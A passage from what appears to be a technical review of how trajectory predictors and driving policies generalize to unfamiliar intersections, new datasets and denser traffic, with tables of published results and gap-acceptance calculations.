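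Collision rates fell for all five models, which makes sense on roads where few paths cross. Navarro and colleagues suggest that displacement errors rose because models must still predict braking and acceleration on straight roads. Higher speeds probably also add to these errors. A 5% error in a car's predicted speed puts the forecast 6 metres off after six seconds at 20 metres per second, but only 1.5 metres off at 5 metres per second.

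Naive's stability above 1 in Environments is more likely due to the training run than to easy, straight roads, because its errors were unusually low on the seen maps too. If Naive's error on seen maps were the reference for both splits, its stability on minFDE would be √(8.04/7.68), or 1.02, instead of 1.35. Stability was also above 1 only on the three displacement measures, at about 1.36 each, compared with 0.91 for miss rate and 0.98 for collision rate.

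Road difficulty remains a confound for the other models. Wayformer's minFDE rose by 8% on roads where Naive's fell by nearly 5%. If Naive's change reflects how much easier the roads are, the unfamiliar maps raised Wayformer's minFDE by about 13% (1.080/0.954), not 8%. But Naive's miss rate rose by 7%, which would suggest that the roads are harder, so we can't tell from this one simple model whether they are easier or harder.

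A second model of the same kind, whose training data include the withheld layouts, would help. Let E_without be the error on the withheld layouts of the model trained without them, E_with the error on the same scenes of the model trained with them, and E_seen the first model's error on familiar layouts. Then

E_without − E_seen = (E_without − E_with) + (E_with − E_seen)

The first bracket is how much unfamiliarity with the site worsens prediction. The second is mainly the difference in difficulty, if the two models were trained equally well. Environments gives only the sum of the two, but several of the experiments at new sites give enough information to examine each one separately.

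### New sites and new types

Quintanar and colleagues ran an early set of such tests on inD and rounD, which are drone recordings of German intersections and roundabouts. Their network, a transformer adapted from pedestrian prediction, used only a vehicle's own past movement, without a map or any data on other road users. It gave a single path 4.8 seconds into the future. These are its errors without the optional heading input:

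| Test data | Training data | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rounD | rounD, same sites mixed | 1.88 | 4.85 |
| rounD, one site at a time | the other two rounD sites | 6.59–6.68 | 16.71–17.04 |
| rounD | inD | 5.87 | 15.08 |
| inD, one site at a time | the other three inD sites | 1.46–7.67 | 3.85–17.22 |
| inD | rounD | 3.27 | 8.35 |

At the roundabouts, moving to a new site multiplied the average error by 3.5. Quintanar and colleagues think that this may be due to a strong imbalance in the amount of data per site. The inD results depend heavily on which intersection is missing. The error was 7.67 metres at the fourth site, for which the training data offered only one similar intersection, and that one was rare in the dataset. (The paper's mixed result for inD, 1.07 metres, includes pedestrians and cyclists, so it isn't a fair reference for the other inD figures,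 which cover only vehicles.)

The network trained on four intersections had a prediction error of 5.87 metres at the roundabouts, compared with about 6.6 metres for the networks trained on two other roundabouts. For this model, training on the same type of site had no visible advantage.

Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, found a similar result with VectorNet, a predictor that does use a map. They trained it at one INTERACTION site at a time and tested it at the others. At an American roundabout, the model trained at a German roundabout had 6.7 times the final error of the model trained at the American one. Models trained at two American intersections had only 2.0 and 2.9 times the error.

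The amount of training data is a likely reason. The German roundabout supplied 10,839 training cases, and the two intersections supplied 127,567 and 48,784. At the German roundabout, the model trained on 99,964 cases from the American roundabout had a 12% lower final error than the model trained there. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. At the American roundabout, the miss rate was 37% for the model from the German roundabout, and 62% and 34% for the two intersection models.

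The 2024 study by Lu and colleagues pooled the INTERACTION sites by type. Their model, GNeVA, predicts a probability distribution over the points a car may reach and then fills in the path, and its design is meant to cope with unfamiliar scenes. The entries are average errors in metres over three seconds, for the best of six paths:

| Tested at | Trained at intersections | Trained at roundabouts | Trained on the full dataset |
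|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Roundabouts | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The intersection-trained model's error rises by 9% from intersections to roundabouts, which Lu and colleagues count as similar performance. On the same roundabout scenes, however, its error is 39% higher than that of the roundabout-trained model and 91% higher than that of the model trained on everything. The rise is only 0.05 metres because unfamiliarity with roundabouts adds 0.17 metres of error, while the easier test scenes reduce it by 0.12 metres.

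The model trained on everything has nearly the same error on both types, so the roundabouts were probably not much easier. More likely, the intersection-trained model was already weak at intersections, where its error was 0.56 metres against a possible 0.31, so its accuracy had less room to fall at roundabouts.

The direction of transfer also seems to matter. At intersections, GNeVA did equally well after training on intersections or roundabouts, but at roundabouts it did clearly worse after training on intersections. Quintanar and colleagues' tests on INTERACTION show a weaker version of this pattern. Training on roundabouts gave an average error of 2.99 metres at intersections, within the range of 2.54 to 3.27 for a new intersection after training on other intersections. Training on intersections gave 5.04 metres at roundabouts, above the 4.27 and 4.46 for a new roundabout after training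 on other roundabouts. This may be because every path through a roundabout involves curves and yielding, while many cars drive straight through an intersection. The rounD result above, where training on intersections did better, doesn't fit this explanation.

### From one dataset to another

Moving to another dataset usually changes the country, the sensors and the mix of road users along with the layout. Schumann and colleagues trained four models on Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded by instrumented vehicles mostly in the United States, and tested them on rounD's German roundabouts. For comparison, they trained the same models on rounD and fine-tuned the Argoverse 2 versions on rounD with a twentieth of the training epochs. The figures are average errors in metres for the best of six sampled paths.

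| Model | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then rounD | rounD only | First column divided by last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 1.8 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 2.4 |
| FJMP | 5.81 | 2.61 | 2.02 | 2.9 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 3.0 |

Without any roundabout training, errors were about two to three times as high. The brief fine-tuning removed most of the gap, and Wayformer ended up slightly better than after training on rounD alone. A developer who can collect some recordings at a new site can therefore recover most of the lost accuracy with a little extra training, at least as measured by displacement error.

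The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the rounD test set was a random subset and the rounD-trained models had probably trained on the same roundabouts. In the same dataset, Quintanar and colleagues' network performed 3.5 times worse on unfamiliar roundabouts than on familiar ones. A fairer reference would be a model trained on other German roundabouts, and the gap between it and a model trained on American streets might be much smaller.

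Models trained only on Argoverse 2 predicted which car would go first at a roundabout almost as well as models trained on rounD. In the test scenes, a car about to enter the roundabout could either go first or yield to a car already inside. Schumann and colleagues measured how well the forecasts separated the two outcomes using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Argoverse 2 models scored 0.966 to 0.984, against 0.974 to 0.990 for the rounD models, even though the positions they predicted were several metres off. However, their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between a predicted probability and the actual frequency, was 0.42 to 0.50. When a car is waiting to turn left, its planner could use such a forecast to rank gaps, but not to judge how risky a particular gap is.

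GNeVA's results on transfer between INTERACTION and the original Argoverse dataset support different conclusions depending on whether the increase in error is measured in metres or as a percentage. On Argoverse, training on INTERACTION instead of Argoverse raised the average error from 0.78 to 0.92 metres. On INTERACTION, training on Argoverse instead raised it from 0.25 to 0.37 metres. Lu and colleagues conclude that GNeVA transfers worse from INTERACTION to Argoverse, and attribute this to INTERACTION's lower diversity. But the increases of 0.14 and 0.12 metres are almost the same, and the percentage increase is larger for transfer from Argoverse to INTERACTION (48%, compared with 18%).

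Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They trained a reduced version of QCNet, a strong published predictor, on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 pairs of training and test datasets. They wanted to know whether they could predict a pair's error without training a predictor for it.

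To do this, they trained a separate network on all 24 datasets to compress each road user's movement, surroundings and map into 32 numbers. The numbers for a whole dataset form a cloud, which they approximated by a normal distribution with a mean and a covariance. The distance between two datasets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the test distribution to the training distribution. In one dimension, with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

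D(test ‖ train) = ln(σ_train/σ_test) + (σ_test² + (μ_test − μ_train)²) / (2σ_train²) − ½

This distance, D, depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. If the means are equal and the standard deviation is 3 for the training data and 1 for the test data, D is 0.65. Swapping the standard deviations raises D to 2.90, because varied training data cover a narrow test set better than narrow training data cover a varied one. The asymmetry can be much larger for real datasets. The divergence was 358 for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse.

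Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.84). For the ratio of mean speeds alone, the correlation was 0.62. When Westny and colleagues fitted a model combining the distance with five simple differences, only speed added much, while dataset size and the average number of road users per scene added little.

The correlation probably overstates how well the method would rank intersections. The 24 datasets include five of pedestrians and six of highways, and a highway model can be expected to do badly in a city. The 0.81 figure combines such obvious cases with transfer between two urban sites. Westny and colleagues also chose details of the distance, such as how to simplify the covariance, partly by how well the resulting distance correlated with these same 552 errors. Each dataset appears in 46 pairs, so the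 pairs aren't independent, and the confidence interval is too narrow if it ignores this.

The distances reflect layout to some extent. In a version of the embedding trained without three of the datasets, rounD was close to openDD, another collection of German roundabouts, with a divergence of 73 for training on openDD and testing on rounD. The divergence was 843 for training on inD's intersections and testing on rounD, but 113 for training on rounD and testing on inD. This agrees with GNeVA's results, in which training on roundabouts carried over to intersections better than training on intersections carried over to roundabouts.

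### Why some errors triple and others rise by a tenth

All of the increases below are in average displacement error, but they answer different questions.

| Change | Error compared with | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| New roundabout in rounD (Quintanar and colleagues) | same network, sites mixed | 3.5 |
| Argoverse 2 to rounD (Schumann and colleagues) | same model trained on rounD | 1.8–3.0 |
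| Intersections to roundabouts (Lu and colleagues, 2024) | same model trained on roundabouts | 1.4 |
| Intersections to roundabouts (Lu and colleagues, 2024) | its own error at intersections | 1.1 |
| Environments, four published models (Navarro and colleagues) | its own error on seen maps | 1.1–1.3 |

The reported increases in error vary partly because they are measured against different baselines. The largest are relative to a model that was, or probably was, trained on the test site, while the smallest are relative to the model's own error at other sites, which may already be high. Changing only the baseline changes GNeVA's result from 1.4 to 1.1.

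The lack of map input is another likely cause. Without a map, a network must infer the road's shape from the first few seconds of movement. At a familiar roundabout, it can use the paths cars usually took in the training data, but at a new one it has no information about where the exits are. The coordinate frame can make this worse. Quintanar and colleagues gave their network changes in position instead of absolute positions, so it couldn't memorize locations directly. But if those changes were measured along the recording's fixed axes, a north-east heading at a known roundabout would still reveal which arm the car was on.

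A predictor can also describe movement relative to the lane. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction*, follow the mapped lanes ahead of each car to get a set of candidate paths, whose number depends on the intersection. Their model, GoalNet, then predicts how far the car will travel along each path and how far it will stray to the side. A car that drives 12 metres through a left turn, 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane, ends at (12, 0.2) in these coordinates whether the exit is at 60° or 90°, so the model doesn't have to learn the two angles separately. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested GoalNet in different cities and report that it generalized better than earlier methods. It does need an accurate map. Because drivers don't always follow lanes, it also adds at least one path that extends the car's current motion.

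The forecast horizon matters because unfamiliar layouts cause errors that appear late. In the left turn, crossing takes four seconds, so a three-second forecast ends inside the intersection and can be nearly right without predicting an exit, while a six-second forecast must include one. At 5 metres per second, two cars that take exits at right angles to each other are 7 metres apart one second after their paths separate and 21 metres apart after three. GNeVA's forecasts covered three seconds, Quintanar and colleagues' 4.8, and STEP's six. Quintanar and colleagues also scored a single predicted path, so a wrong exit counted fully towards the error, while the other studies scored the best of six paths. None of the studies varied only the horizon across new sites, so its contribution to the difference in their results is unknown.

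The training data probably matter most. GNeVA's error at intersections fell from 0.56 to 0.31 metres when it was trained on the full dataset instead of only intersections. The full dataset is both larger and more varied, so this result alone doesn't show which property helped. Westny and colleagues' results suggest that relevance matters more than size. For each test dataset, they picked one training dataset by a fixed rule and compared the resulting error with that of the best possible choice. On average, the error was 243% higher when they picked the largest dataset, 70% higher with the closest mean speed, and 21% higher with the smallest KL divergence.

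## Traffic density and its effects

In Westny and colleagues' comparison of 24 datasets, the average number of road users per scene explained little of how well a predictor transferred. That number is a poor guide to the traffic a vehicle has to deal with, so traffic may still matter. Researchers use "density" for several different quantities, and the table gives example values for them in one hypothetical left turn.

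| Quantity | What it counts | Value in the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Density | vehicles per length of road | 20 oncoming vehicles per kilometre |
| Flow | vehicles passing a point per hour | 900 oncoming vehicles per hour |
| Agents per scene | every road user in the recording | 140, including parked cars and pedestrians |
| Simulator setting | whatever the software lets the tester adjust | 0.75 of the maximum number of actors |
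| Relevant agents | road users that influence what the ego vehicle should do | 3 oncoming cars |

These quantities don't have to rise together. A longer-range sensor adds agents to the scene without adding traffic, and a full car park beside the road adds dozens of agents that the ego vehicle can ignore. The Waymo scenarios that Navarro and colleagues used contain up to about 500 background agents (those with no influence on the ego vehicle), but only up to about 50 other agents. A simulator setting of 0.75 can be interpreted outside that simulator only if the tester also reports how many vehicles the setting produces and on how much road.

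### Equal flow at two densities

Flow is density times mean speed, so a few fast cars can produce the same flow as many slow ones. For example, 20 oncoming cars per kilometre at 45 km/h give a flow of 900 cars per hour, as do 100 cars per kilometre at 9 km/h. The first is free-flowing traffic with a car every 50 metres, while the second is a crawling queue with a car every 10 metres, leaving gaps of about 5.5 metres if each car is 4.5 metres long.

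Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, report both throughput and average speed because throughput alone can't distinguish congested traffic from free-flowing traffic.

The difference matters for the left turn. In both cases one car passes the crossing point every 4 seconds on average, measured from front bumper to front bumper. But each car also blocks the crossing point while it passes, for 0.4 seconds at 45 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 9 km/h. The crossing point is therefore clear for an average of 3.6 seconds between cars in the free traffic and 2.2 seconds in the queue, so setting only the flow does not fix how hard the turn is.

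### Waiting for a gap

In free traffic, flow determines how long the ego vehicle has to wait, provided that the cars arrive at random. Let q be the flow in vehicles per second. Divide the next t seconds into n very short slices, each with a chance of qt/n that a car arrives. The chance that no car arrives in any slice is (1 − qt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−qt) as the slices get shorter. The headway, the time between one car and the next, therefore exceeds t with probability

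P(headway > t) = e^(−qt)

The ego vehicle takes 4 seconds to cross. With a margin of one second before and after, it needs a gap of T = 6 seconds. At 480 oncoming cars per hour, q is 0.133 cars per second and the chance that a gap is long enough is e^(−0.8), or 0.45. At 960 per hour, the chance is e^(−1.6), or 0.20.

The mean wait depends on how many gaps the ego vehicle has to reject and how long they last. If p = e^(−qT) is the chance that a gap is long enough, the average number of rejected gaps is (1 − p)/p. A rejected gap lasts 1/q − Tp/(1 − p) seconds on average. Multiplying the two gives

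mean wait = (e^(qT) − 1)/q − T

| Oncoming flow | Chance that a gap is long enough | Mean number of rejected gaps | Mean length of a rejected gap | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 per hour | 0.45 | 1.2 | 2.6 s | 3.2 s |
| 960 per hour | 0.20 | 4.0 | 2.2 s | 8.8 s |

Doubling the flow nearly triples the wait and changes the situations a policy encounters in training. At 480 vehicles per hour, the ego vehicle has to reject ten or more gaps in about one turn in 400, compared with one in ten at 960 vehicles per hour. A policy trained in light traffic may hardly ever have waited that long, and it could behave quite differently after a long wait than it usually does.

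Even a policy whose judgement stays exactly the same will have more accidents. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of the gaps that are too short, whatever the traffic. The chance of such a mistake in one turn is then

0.01(1 − p) / (p + 0.01(1 − p))

which is 1.2% at 480 cars per hour and 3.8% at 960. The error rate per turn triples because the ego vehicle faces more short gaps, although its error rate per gap is unchanged. A tester who reports only failures per turn can't tell this policy from one that judges gaps worse in heavy traffic. Reporting mistakes per gap as well would separate the two.

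### Why risk need not rise steadily

The formula assumes random arrivals, but real traffic is often more regular or more bunched. At 960 cars per hour, a car passes every 3.75 seconds on average. If the cars are evenly spaced, a 6-second gap never occurs. If they travel in groups of four, with 2 seconds between cars, a 9-second gap follows every group, and the ego vehicle never waits more than a few seconds.

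Traffic signals cause this kind of bunching. Suppose the ego vehicle and the oncoming cars share a 30-second green phase in a 60-second cycle, and one queued car leaves every 2 seconds. At 480 oncoming cars per hour, an average of 4 are waiting when the light turns green. The queue takes 4/(0.5 − 0.133), or about 11 seconds, to clear, because more cars join while it is moving. For the remaining 19 seconds of green, oncoming cars arrive at random.

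At 960 cars per hour, 8 cars wait and the queue would need 34 seconds to clear, which is longer than the green phase. The ego vehicle hardly ever has to judge a gap, because every headway is 2 seconds and obviously too short. It has to complete the turn when the light changes and the oncoming cars stop. The danger is then an oncoming driver who speeds up to get through, so the policy faces a different test than at 480 cars per hour.

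Congestion also lowers speeds. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a driver needs about 26 metres to stop from 45 km/h but only 3 metres from 9 km/h. A collision at 9 km/h involves one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy of one at 45 km/h. A driver in a slow queue can leave a space for the ego vehicle to turn through. But the queue may hide a cyclist, or the exit road may be full, so that the ego vehicle has to stop halfway across.

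As traffic increases, a turn can therefore become more dangerous up to some point, then slower but less likely to injure anyone. A test at only two densities would miss a peak between them. Collision rate alone would not show the change in severity, because a bump at walking pace counts the same as a crash at 45 km/h.

### Prediction error by number of agents

Recent studies that group scenes by number of agents differ on whether more agents make prediction harder. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) divides nuScenes scenes into four such groups. With map input, average displacement error fell from 2.07 metres in scenes with one agent to 1.82 metres in scenes with nine or more, and final error fell from 4.67 to 3.71 metres.

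*V2X-RECT* (2025), a study of prediction with data shared between vehicles and roadside equipment, reports the opposite result for an existing model, V2INet. As the number of agents increased across four groups of scenes, V2INet's minADE rose from 0.96 to 1.51 metres and its miss rate from 29% to 33%. In *A Trajectory Generator for High-Density Traffic and Diverse Agent-Interaction Scenarios* (2025), QCNet and DeMo, two predictors trained on Argoverse 2, also became clearly worse as the number of agents passed 50, 70 and 90.

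Speed probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In six seconds, an oncoming car covers 75 metres in free traffic at 45 km/h and 15 metres in the queue at 9 km/h. A forecast that puts the car 1.5 metres short is wrong by 2% of the distance in free traffic and 10% in the queue. A model can thus become worse at predicting how cars move while its error in metres falls. Those 1.5 metres also matter more in the queue, where cars are 5.5 metres apart. Dividing each error by the distance travelled, or by the error of a constant-speed forecast on the same scene, would make the groups easier to compare.

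*V2X-RECT* uses speed to explain a change in its results with more than 490 agents. It suggests that drivers in very dense traffic change lanes and overtake less, and that slower traffic is steadier and easier to predict. The wording is confusing because the paper calls the change a slight degradation, but the explanation would fit an improvement.

The studies also cover different ranges of agent counts. "Many agents" means nine or more in the nuScenes study, more than 50 in the Argoverse 2 study and several hundred in *V2X-RECT*. Going from one agent to nine may mostly help a predictor, since the car ahead shows where the lane goes and how fast traffic is moving, while going from 50 to 90 mostly adds agents that the model has to ignore.

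*Beyond ADE and FDE* argues that additional agents can mislead a predictor and that a map helps the predictor filter them out. With a map, final error was lower in scenes with nine or more agents than in scenes with four to eight (3.71 metres against 3.88). Without a map, it was almost the same (4.17 against 4.15). The map seems to help more in the busier scenes, but the 2-centimetre difference without a map is no evidence that the extra agents misled the model.

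Models may also do badly in dense scenes because these scenes are rare in the training data, rather than because they are inherently hard. In the Argoverse 2 study, adding synthetic dense scenes to the training data reduced QCNet's minADE by 9.7% and DeMo's by 5.3%. This is consistent with a shortage of dense scenes in the original data, although more varied training data might have helped even without such a shortage.

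Displacement error is also less informative in dense traffic. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), simple error measures are often sufficient where there is little interaction, such as on highways. At a busy intersection, a forecast half a metre off may put an oncoming car on the wrong side of the ego vehicle's path, so a tester would also want to know whether the model correctly predicted who goes first.

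### Agents that should make no difference

An alternative is to hold the relevant traffic constant and vary only the agents that a model should ignore. For *CausalAgents* (2022), human labellers marked the agents that influence the ego vehicle's driving in scenes from the Waymo dataset. The test then removes some or all of the other agents and runs the predictor again. Since the removed agents had no influence, the forecast for the ego vehicle should stay the same.

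Removing irrelevant agents changed minADE by no more than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but by at least 1 metre in a long tail of scenes, and by up to 8 metres in some. The models were more sensitive when more agents were removed. In a significant share of scenes the error fell, which suggests that the irrelevant agents had been misleading the model. Larger training sets and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training scenes, made the models more robust.

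The design compares two runs of each scene. Road layout, speed and the ego vehicle's manoeuvre are the same in both, so none of them can explain a change in the forecast.

The test's weak point is its labels. According to *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023), labellers judge the agents one at a time, but the test removes them in groups. Suppose two oncoming cars approach side by side. If either car were removed, the ego vehicle would still have to wait for the other, so a labeller who considers each car separately could mark both as irrelevant. If both were removed, the ego vehicle could turn at once. A model that still predicts waiting would then pass the test, and one that correctly predicts the turn would fail.

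Navarro and colleagues used these labels for their BackgroundAgents benchmark, which withholds the 15% of scenarios with the most background agents. The table shows how the models' errors changed from the seen to the unseen scenarios.

| Model | minFDE, seen (m) | minFDE, unseen (m) | Change in minFDE | Change in minADE | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 | 12.76 | +12.3% | +6.5% | −12.5% |
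| AutoBot | 2.63 | 3.34 | +27.4% | +30.2% | +12.4% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 | 5.45 | +23.2% | +35.1% | −33.7% |
| Wayformer | 2.43 | 2.94 | +21.3% | +22.7% | −36.8% |
| MTR | 3.24 | 3.93 | +21.3% | +24.3% | −39.1% |

The paper is unclear about what the models received as input in the unseen scenarios. Its method section describes the test set as "perturbed counterparts" with the background agents masked out, although the training scenarios keep theirs. Models would then be tested in artificially empty scenes. The appendix instead describes test scenarios densely populated with background agents.

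Masking seems more likely. The method section is explicit about it, and the counts in the appendix could describe the scenarios before masking. Navarro and colleagues also attribute the lower collision rates to predictions rarely colliding with non-background agents, which makes most sense if the background agents were removed. Collision rates fell by more than a third for three of the models, which would be surprising in scenes with hundreds of extra agents to hit.

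Naive's result doesn't fit so well. Its forecasts are more than 12 metres off, so they should collide with whatever is nearby, and removing most of the agents should have reduced its collision rate by far more than 12.5%. One possible explanation is that Navarro and colleagues removed the agents from the models' input but not from the collision check, though this isn't clear from the paper.

The result doesn't isolate density, whether or not the background agents were masked. If they were, the shift is towards fewer visible agents. If they weren't, the scenarios with the most background agents probably also differ from the rest in other ways, such as speed, location and the ego vehicle's manoeuvre.

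Naive forecasts the ego vehicle's path from its past path alone, so other agents can't affect the forecast. Its final error still rose by 12% in the withheld scenarios, which means that the ego vehicle's movement was harder to predict there, unless Naive's single training run happened to suit the seen scenarios.

Dividing each model's increase by Naive's roughly corrects for differences in the ego vehicle's own movement. After this correction, Wayformer's minFDE rose by 8% instead of 21% (1.213/1.123), and the four published models' minFDE rose by 8 to 13%. The corrected increases in minADE are larger, at 15 to 27%. Something other than the ego vehicle's own movement therefore probably made these scenarios harder for the models. It could be the masking, the crowding or the surroundings.

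Running the same trained models on the withheld scenarios with and without the background agents would mostly separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the scenario choice. The difference between the two runs would be the effect of the agents, and the rest of the increase would come from the choice of scenarios.

Even then, the result would provide little evidence about heavy traffic at a left turn. Navarro and colleagues split the scenarios only by the number of background agents, and found afterwards that the number of other agents had a similar distribution in the training and test sets. So the withheld scenarios differ mainly in how many agents the ego vehicle can disregard, rather than how many it has to wait for.

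### Driving policies in denser traffic

In closed-loop tests, more traffic usually means more collisions. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained reinforcement-learning policies to cross intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. Each policy receives a camera image and laser-scanner data, then chooses a target speed and a position within the lane, which a conventional planner turns into a path. They tested the policies at three intersections not used in training.

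Density in this study is the number of actors, including static obstacles as well as vehicles, as a share of the maximum the scenario allows. Abouelazm and colleagues compared three reward functions. The simplest rewards progress and penalises breaking traffic rules. The next adds terms for driving style and comfort, and the complete version also penalises risk, based on distance to other actors and time to collision. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

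| Reward | Collisions at density 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 | Expected at 1.0 from exposure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 42.5% | 55.6% | 61.9% | 66.9% |
| With style and comfort | 35.5% | 53.9% | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| Complete, with risk | 19.6% | 30.5% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

With the complete reward, doubling the density doubled the collision rate and reduced the success rate from 73% to 48%. The policy also drove more slowly, averaging 2.8 metres per second instead of 3.5, but this did not offset the effect of the denser traffic.

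As with the short gaps, a policy can collide more often in denser traffic without becoming worse at handling each actor. If every actor adds the same independent chance of a collision, doubling the density squares the probability of a collision-free run. That probability is 0.804 at density 0.5, so it would be 0.804², or 0.646, at density 1.0. The expected collision rate is then 35.4%, not far from the 38.8% Abouelazm and colleagues measured. At density 0.75, the same calculation gives 27.9%, against a measured 30.5%.

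So most of the increase may reflect more chances to collide. The calculation is crude, because actors aren't independent and some runs end off the road before the ego vehicle meets every actor, but it gives a baseline for detecting a real loss of skill. At density 1.0, the policy with the style and comfort terms is slightly above that baseline, and the simplest policy is below it.

The ranking of the rewards also depends on density. Adding style and comfort to the reward reduced collisions by 7 percentage points at a density of 0.5 but made almost no difference at 1.0. A developer who tested only in moderate traffic would have expected a benefit that largely disappears in dense traffic.

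At most 1% of runs timed out in any condition, so hesitation was not the problem. The share of runs that ended off the road rose with density for the complete reward, from 7% to 13%, but fell for the simplest reward, from 23% to 17%. These off-road rates are not comparable across densities, because collision rates differ so much and a run that ends in an early collision cannot leave the road later.

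Zhang and colleagues' study of congestion instead varied traffic flow, at a motorway merge rather than an intersection. Their policies control some of the vehicles on the main road and are meant to keep traffic moving by smoothing out the waves of braking that form when cars join from a ramp. The researchers trained 30 policies in the SUMO simulator, one for each combination of three main-road inflows (1,650, 1,850 and 2,000 vehicles per hour), two ways of placing the automated vehicles and five shares of automated vehicles. They evaluated each policy 100 times in each test condition, using the same set of random seeds.

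A policy trained at an inflow of 1,650 vehicles per hour lost throughput and average speed as the inflow rose towards 2,000. Some loss is inevitable, because human-driven traffic also becomes congested in this range. Zhang and colleagues plot human traffic alongside the policy, so readers can see how much the automated vehicles contribute at each inflow. Tests of collision rates seldom include a comparable baseline, such as the rate for a simple rule-based driver in the same traffic.

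The policy that did best across the range was trained at the highest inflow, with 30% automated vehicles placed at random. It improved on human traffic even when only 1% of vehicles were automated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high inflow produces both dense and sparse stretches of road, while low inflow produces mostly sparse ones. Training at high inflow may therefore give a policy practice in both conditions. Policies trained with randomly placed automated vehicles also outperformed those trained with evenly placed ones, including in tests where the vehicles were evenly placed. Zhang and colleagues again suggest that more varied training data were the reason.

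These results support training in heavy traffic, but they don't show that a policy for the left turn would benefit in the same way. Zhang and colleagues measured throughput and speed, not collisions. Inflow is only the demand at the edge of the simulation, so a bad policy faces denser traffic than a good one at the same inflow.

Adding vehicles can also have almost no effect. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial vehicle to cause collisions that the ego vehicle could physically have avoided. They added 30 or 50 ordinary vehicles to one of their test scenarios, an unprotected left turn in CARLA, and left the adversarial vehicle unchanged. The table shows the collision rates of three reinforcement-learning controllers, named after their training algorithms.

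| Added vehicles | SAC | PPO | TD3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| 30 | 99% | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| 50 | 99% | 85% | 88% | 91% |

These controllers were already colliding in nearly nine runs out of ten, so their collision rate had little room to rise, and SAC's had almost none. The results are therefore not evidence that the controllers are robust to density. Ruan and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the adversarial vehicle.

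The controllers also receive only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the forward speed, the turning speed and whether there is a vehicle in front. They have no direct information about an oncoming car in the next lane or the gap behind it. Extra traffic can block their way or change when they meet other vehicles, but it can't change how they judge gaps.

A better test of density would use controllers that usually avoid colliding with the adversarial vehicle. Ruan and colleagues tested some in a separate experiment on the same type of turn, without the extra traffic. TransFuser, which drives from camera and laser-scanner data, collided in 16% of the runs, and CARLA's built-in autopilot in 11%. Because these rates are low, adding 50 vehicles could visibly change them. It would also help to report how many of the added vehicles came near the intersection, because 50 vehicles spread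 over a town may leave the oncoming lane nearly empty.

### Interaction intensity

If what matters is how closely vehicles' paths conflict in time, a tester can vary that directly and keep the number of vehicles constant. Li, Temmen and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity*, did this with two vehicles, one circulating in a German roundabout and one entering it. Their measure is the arrival-time gap, the difference between the times at which the two vehicles would reach the point where their paths meet:

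arrival-time gap = |t_circulating − t_entering|

For the left turn, suppose an oncoming car is 42 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 14 metres per second, so it would arrive in 3 seconds. The ego vehicle is 5 metres from the same point and travelling at 2.5 metres per second, so it would arrive in 2 seconds. The gap between them is therefore 1 second. The smallest gap during the approach summarises how close the encounter was.

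Li and colleagues trained a generative model on recorded trajectories from the roundabout. The model produces route and timing separately, so they could change when a car arrives without changing its route. They first generated an entering car that ignores the circulating car, and shifted the circulating car in time until the smallest gap between their arrival times fell in a chosen range. They then generated the entering car again on the same route, this time yielding to the circulating car.

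In encounters with a gap of less than 2 seconds, yielding increased the mean smallest gap from 0.99 to 1.84 seconds and the mean distance between the cars when the gap was smallest from 6.3 to 8.9 metres. In encounters with a gap of 2 to 4 seconds, the mean smallest gap rose only from 2.97 to 3.27 seconds. A human driver would also brake for a close conflict and hardly react to a distant one.

A factor λ between 0 and 1, called the "interaction intensity", sets how strongly the entering car yields. Despite its name, a higher λ makes the encounter safer because the entering car gives way more. In 110 runs, the gap generally grew as λ rose, but in a few it ended up smaller than the target. A tester should therefore measure the gap each run produced and not rely on λ alone.

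The method suits a policy that drives the circulating car and has to cope with another car that fails to yield. In the left turn, the ego vehicle should yield, so the tester has to measure its yielding and can't set it. The time shift would still work. With two vehicles in every run, moving the oncoming car forwards or backwards by half a second at a time would show the gap at which the policy starts to go first and the gap at which it starts to collide.

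A test with two vehicles can't reproduce all the effects of heavy traffic. The ego vehicle doesn't have to reject one gap after another, no car blocks its view of another, and no queue blocks the exit. Density is still the right variable for studying these effects, and arrival-time gaps are most useful as a measurement within each density level. If the gaps get shorter as the tester adds vehicles, the traffic has become harder in the intended way. If the gaps stay the same, the added vehicles probably don't affect the ego vehicle, and an unchanged collision rate is no evidence of robustness.

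## Driving policies at intersections they were not trained on

At an unfamiliar intersection, a small error by a driving policy can grow into a failed turn. If the policy steers towards the wrong exit, it has to continue from wherever that puts the ego vehicle. When a trajectory predictor wrongly predicts which exit an oncoming car will take, the error doesn't carry over, because its next forecast starts again from the recording.

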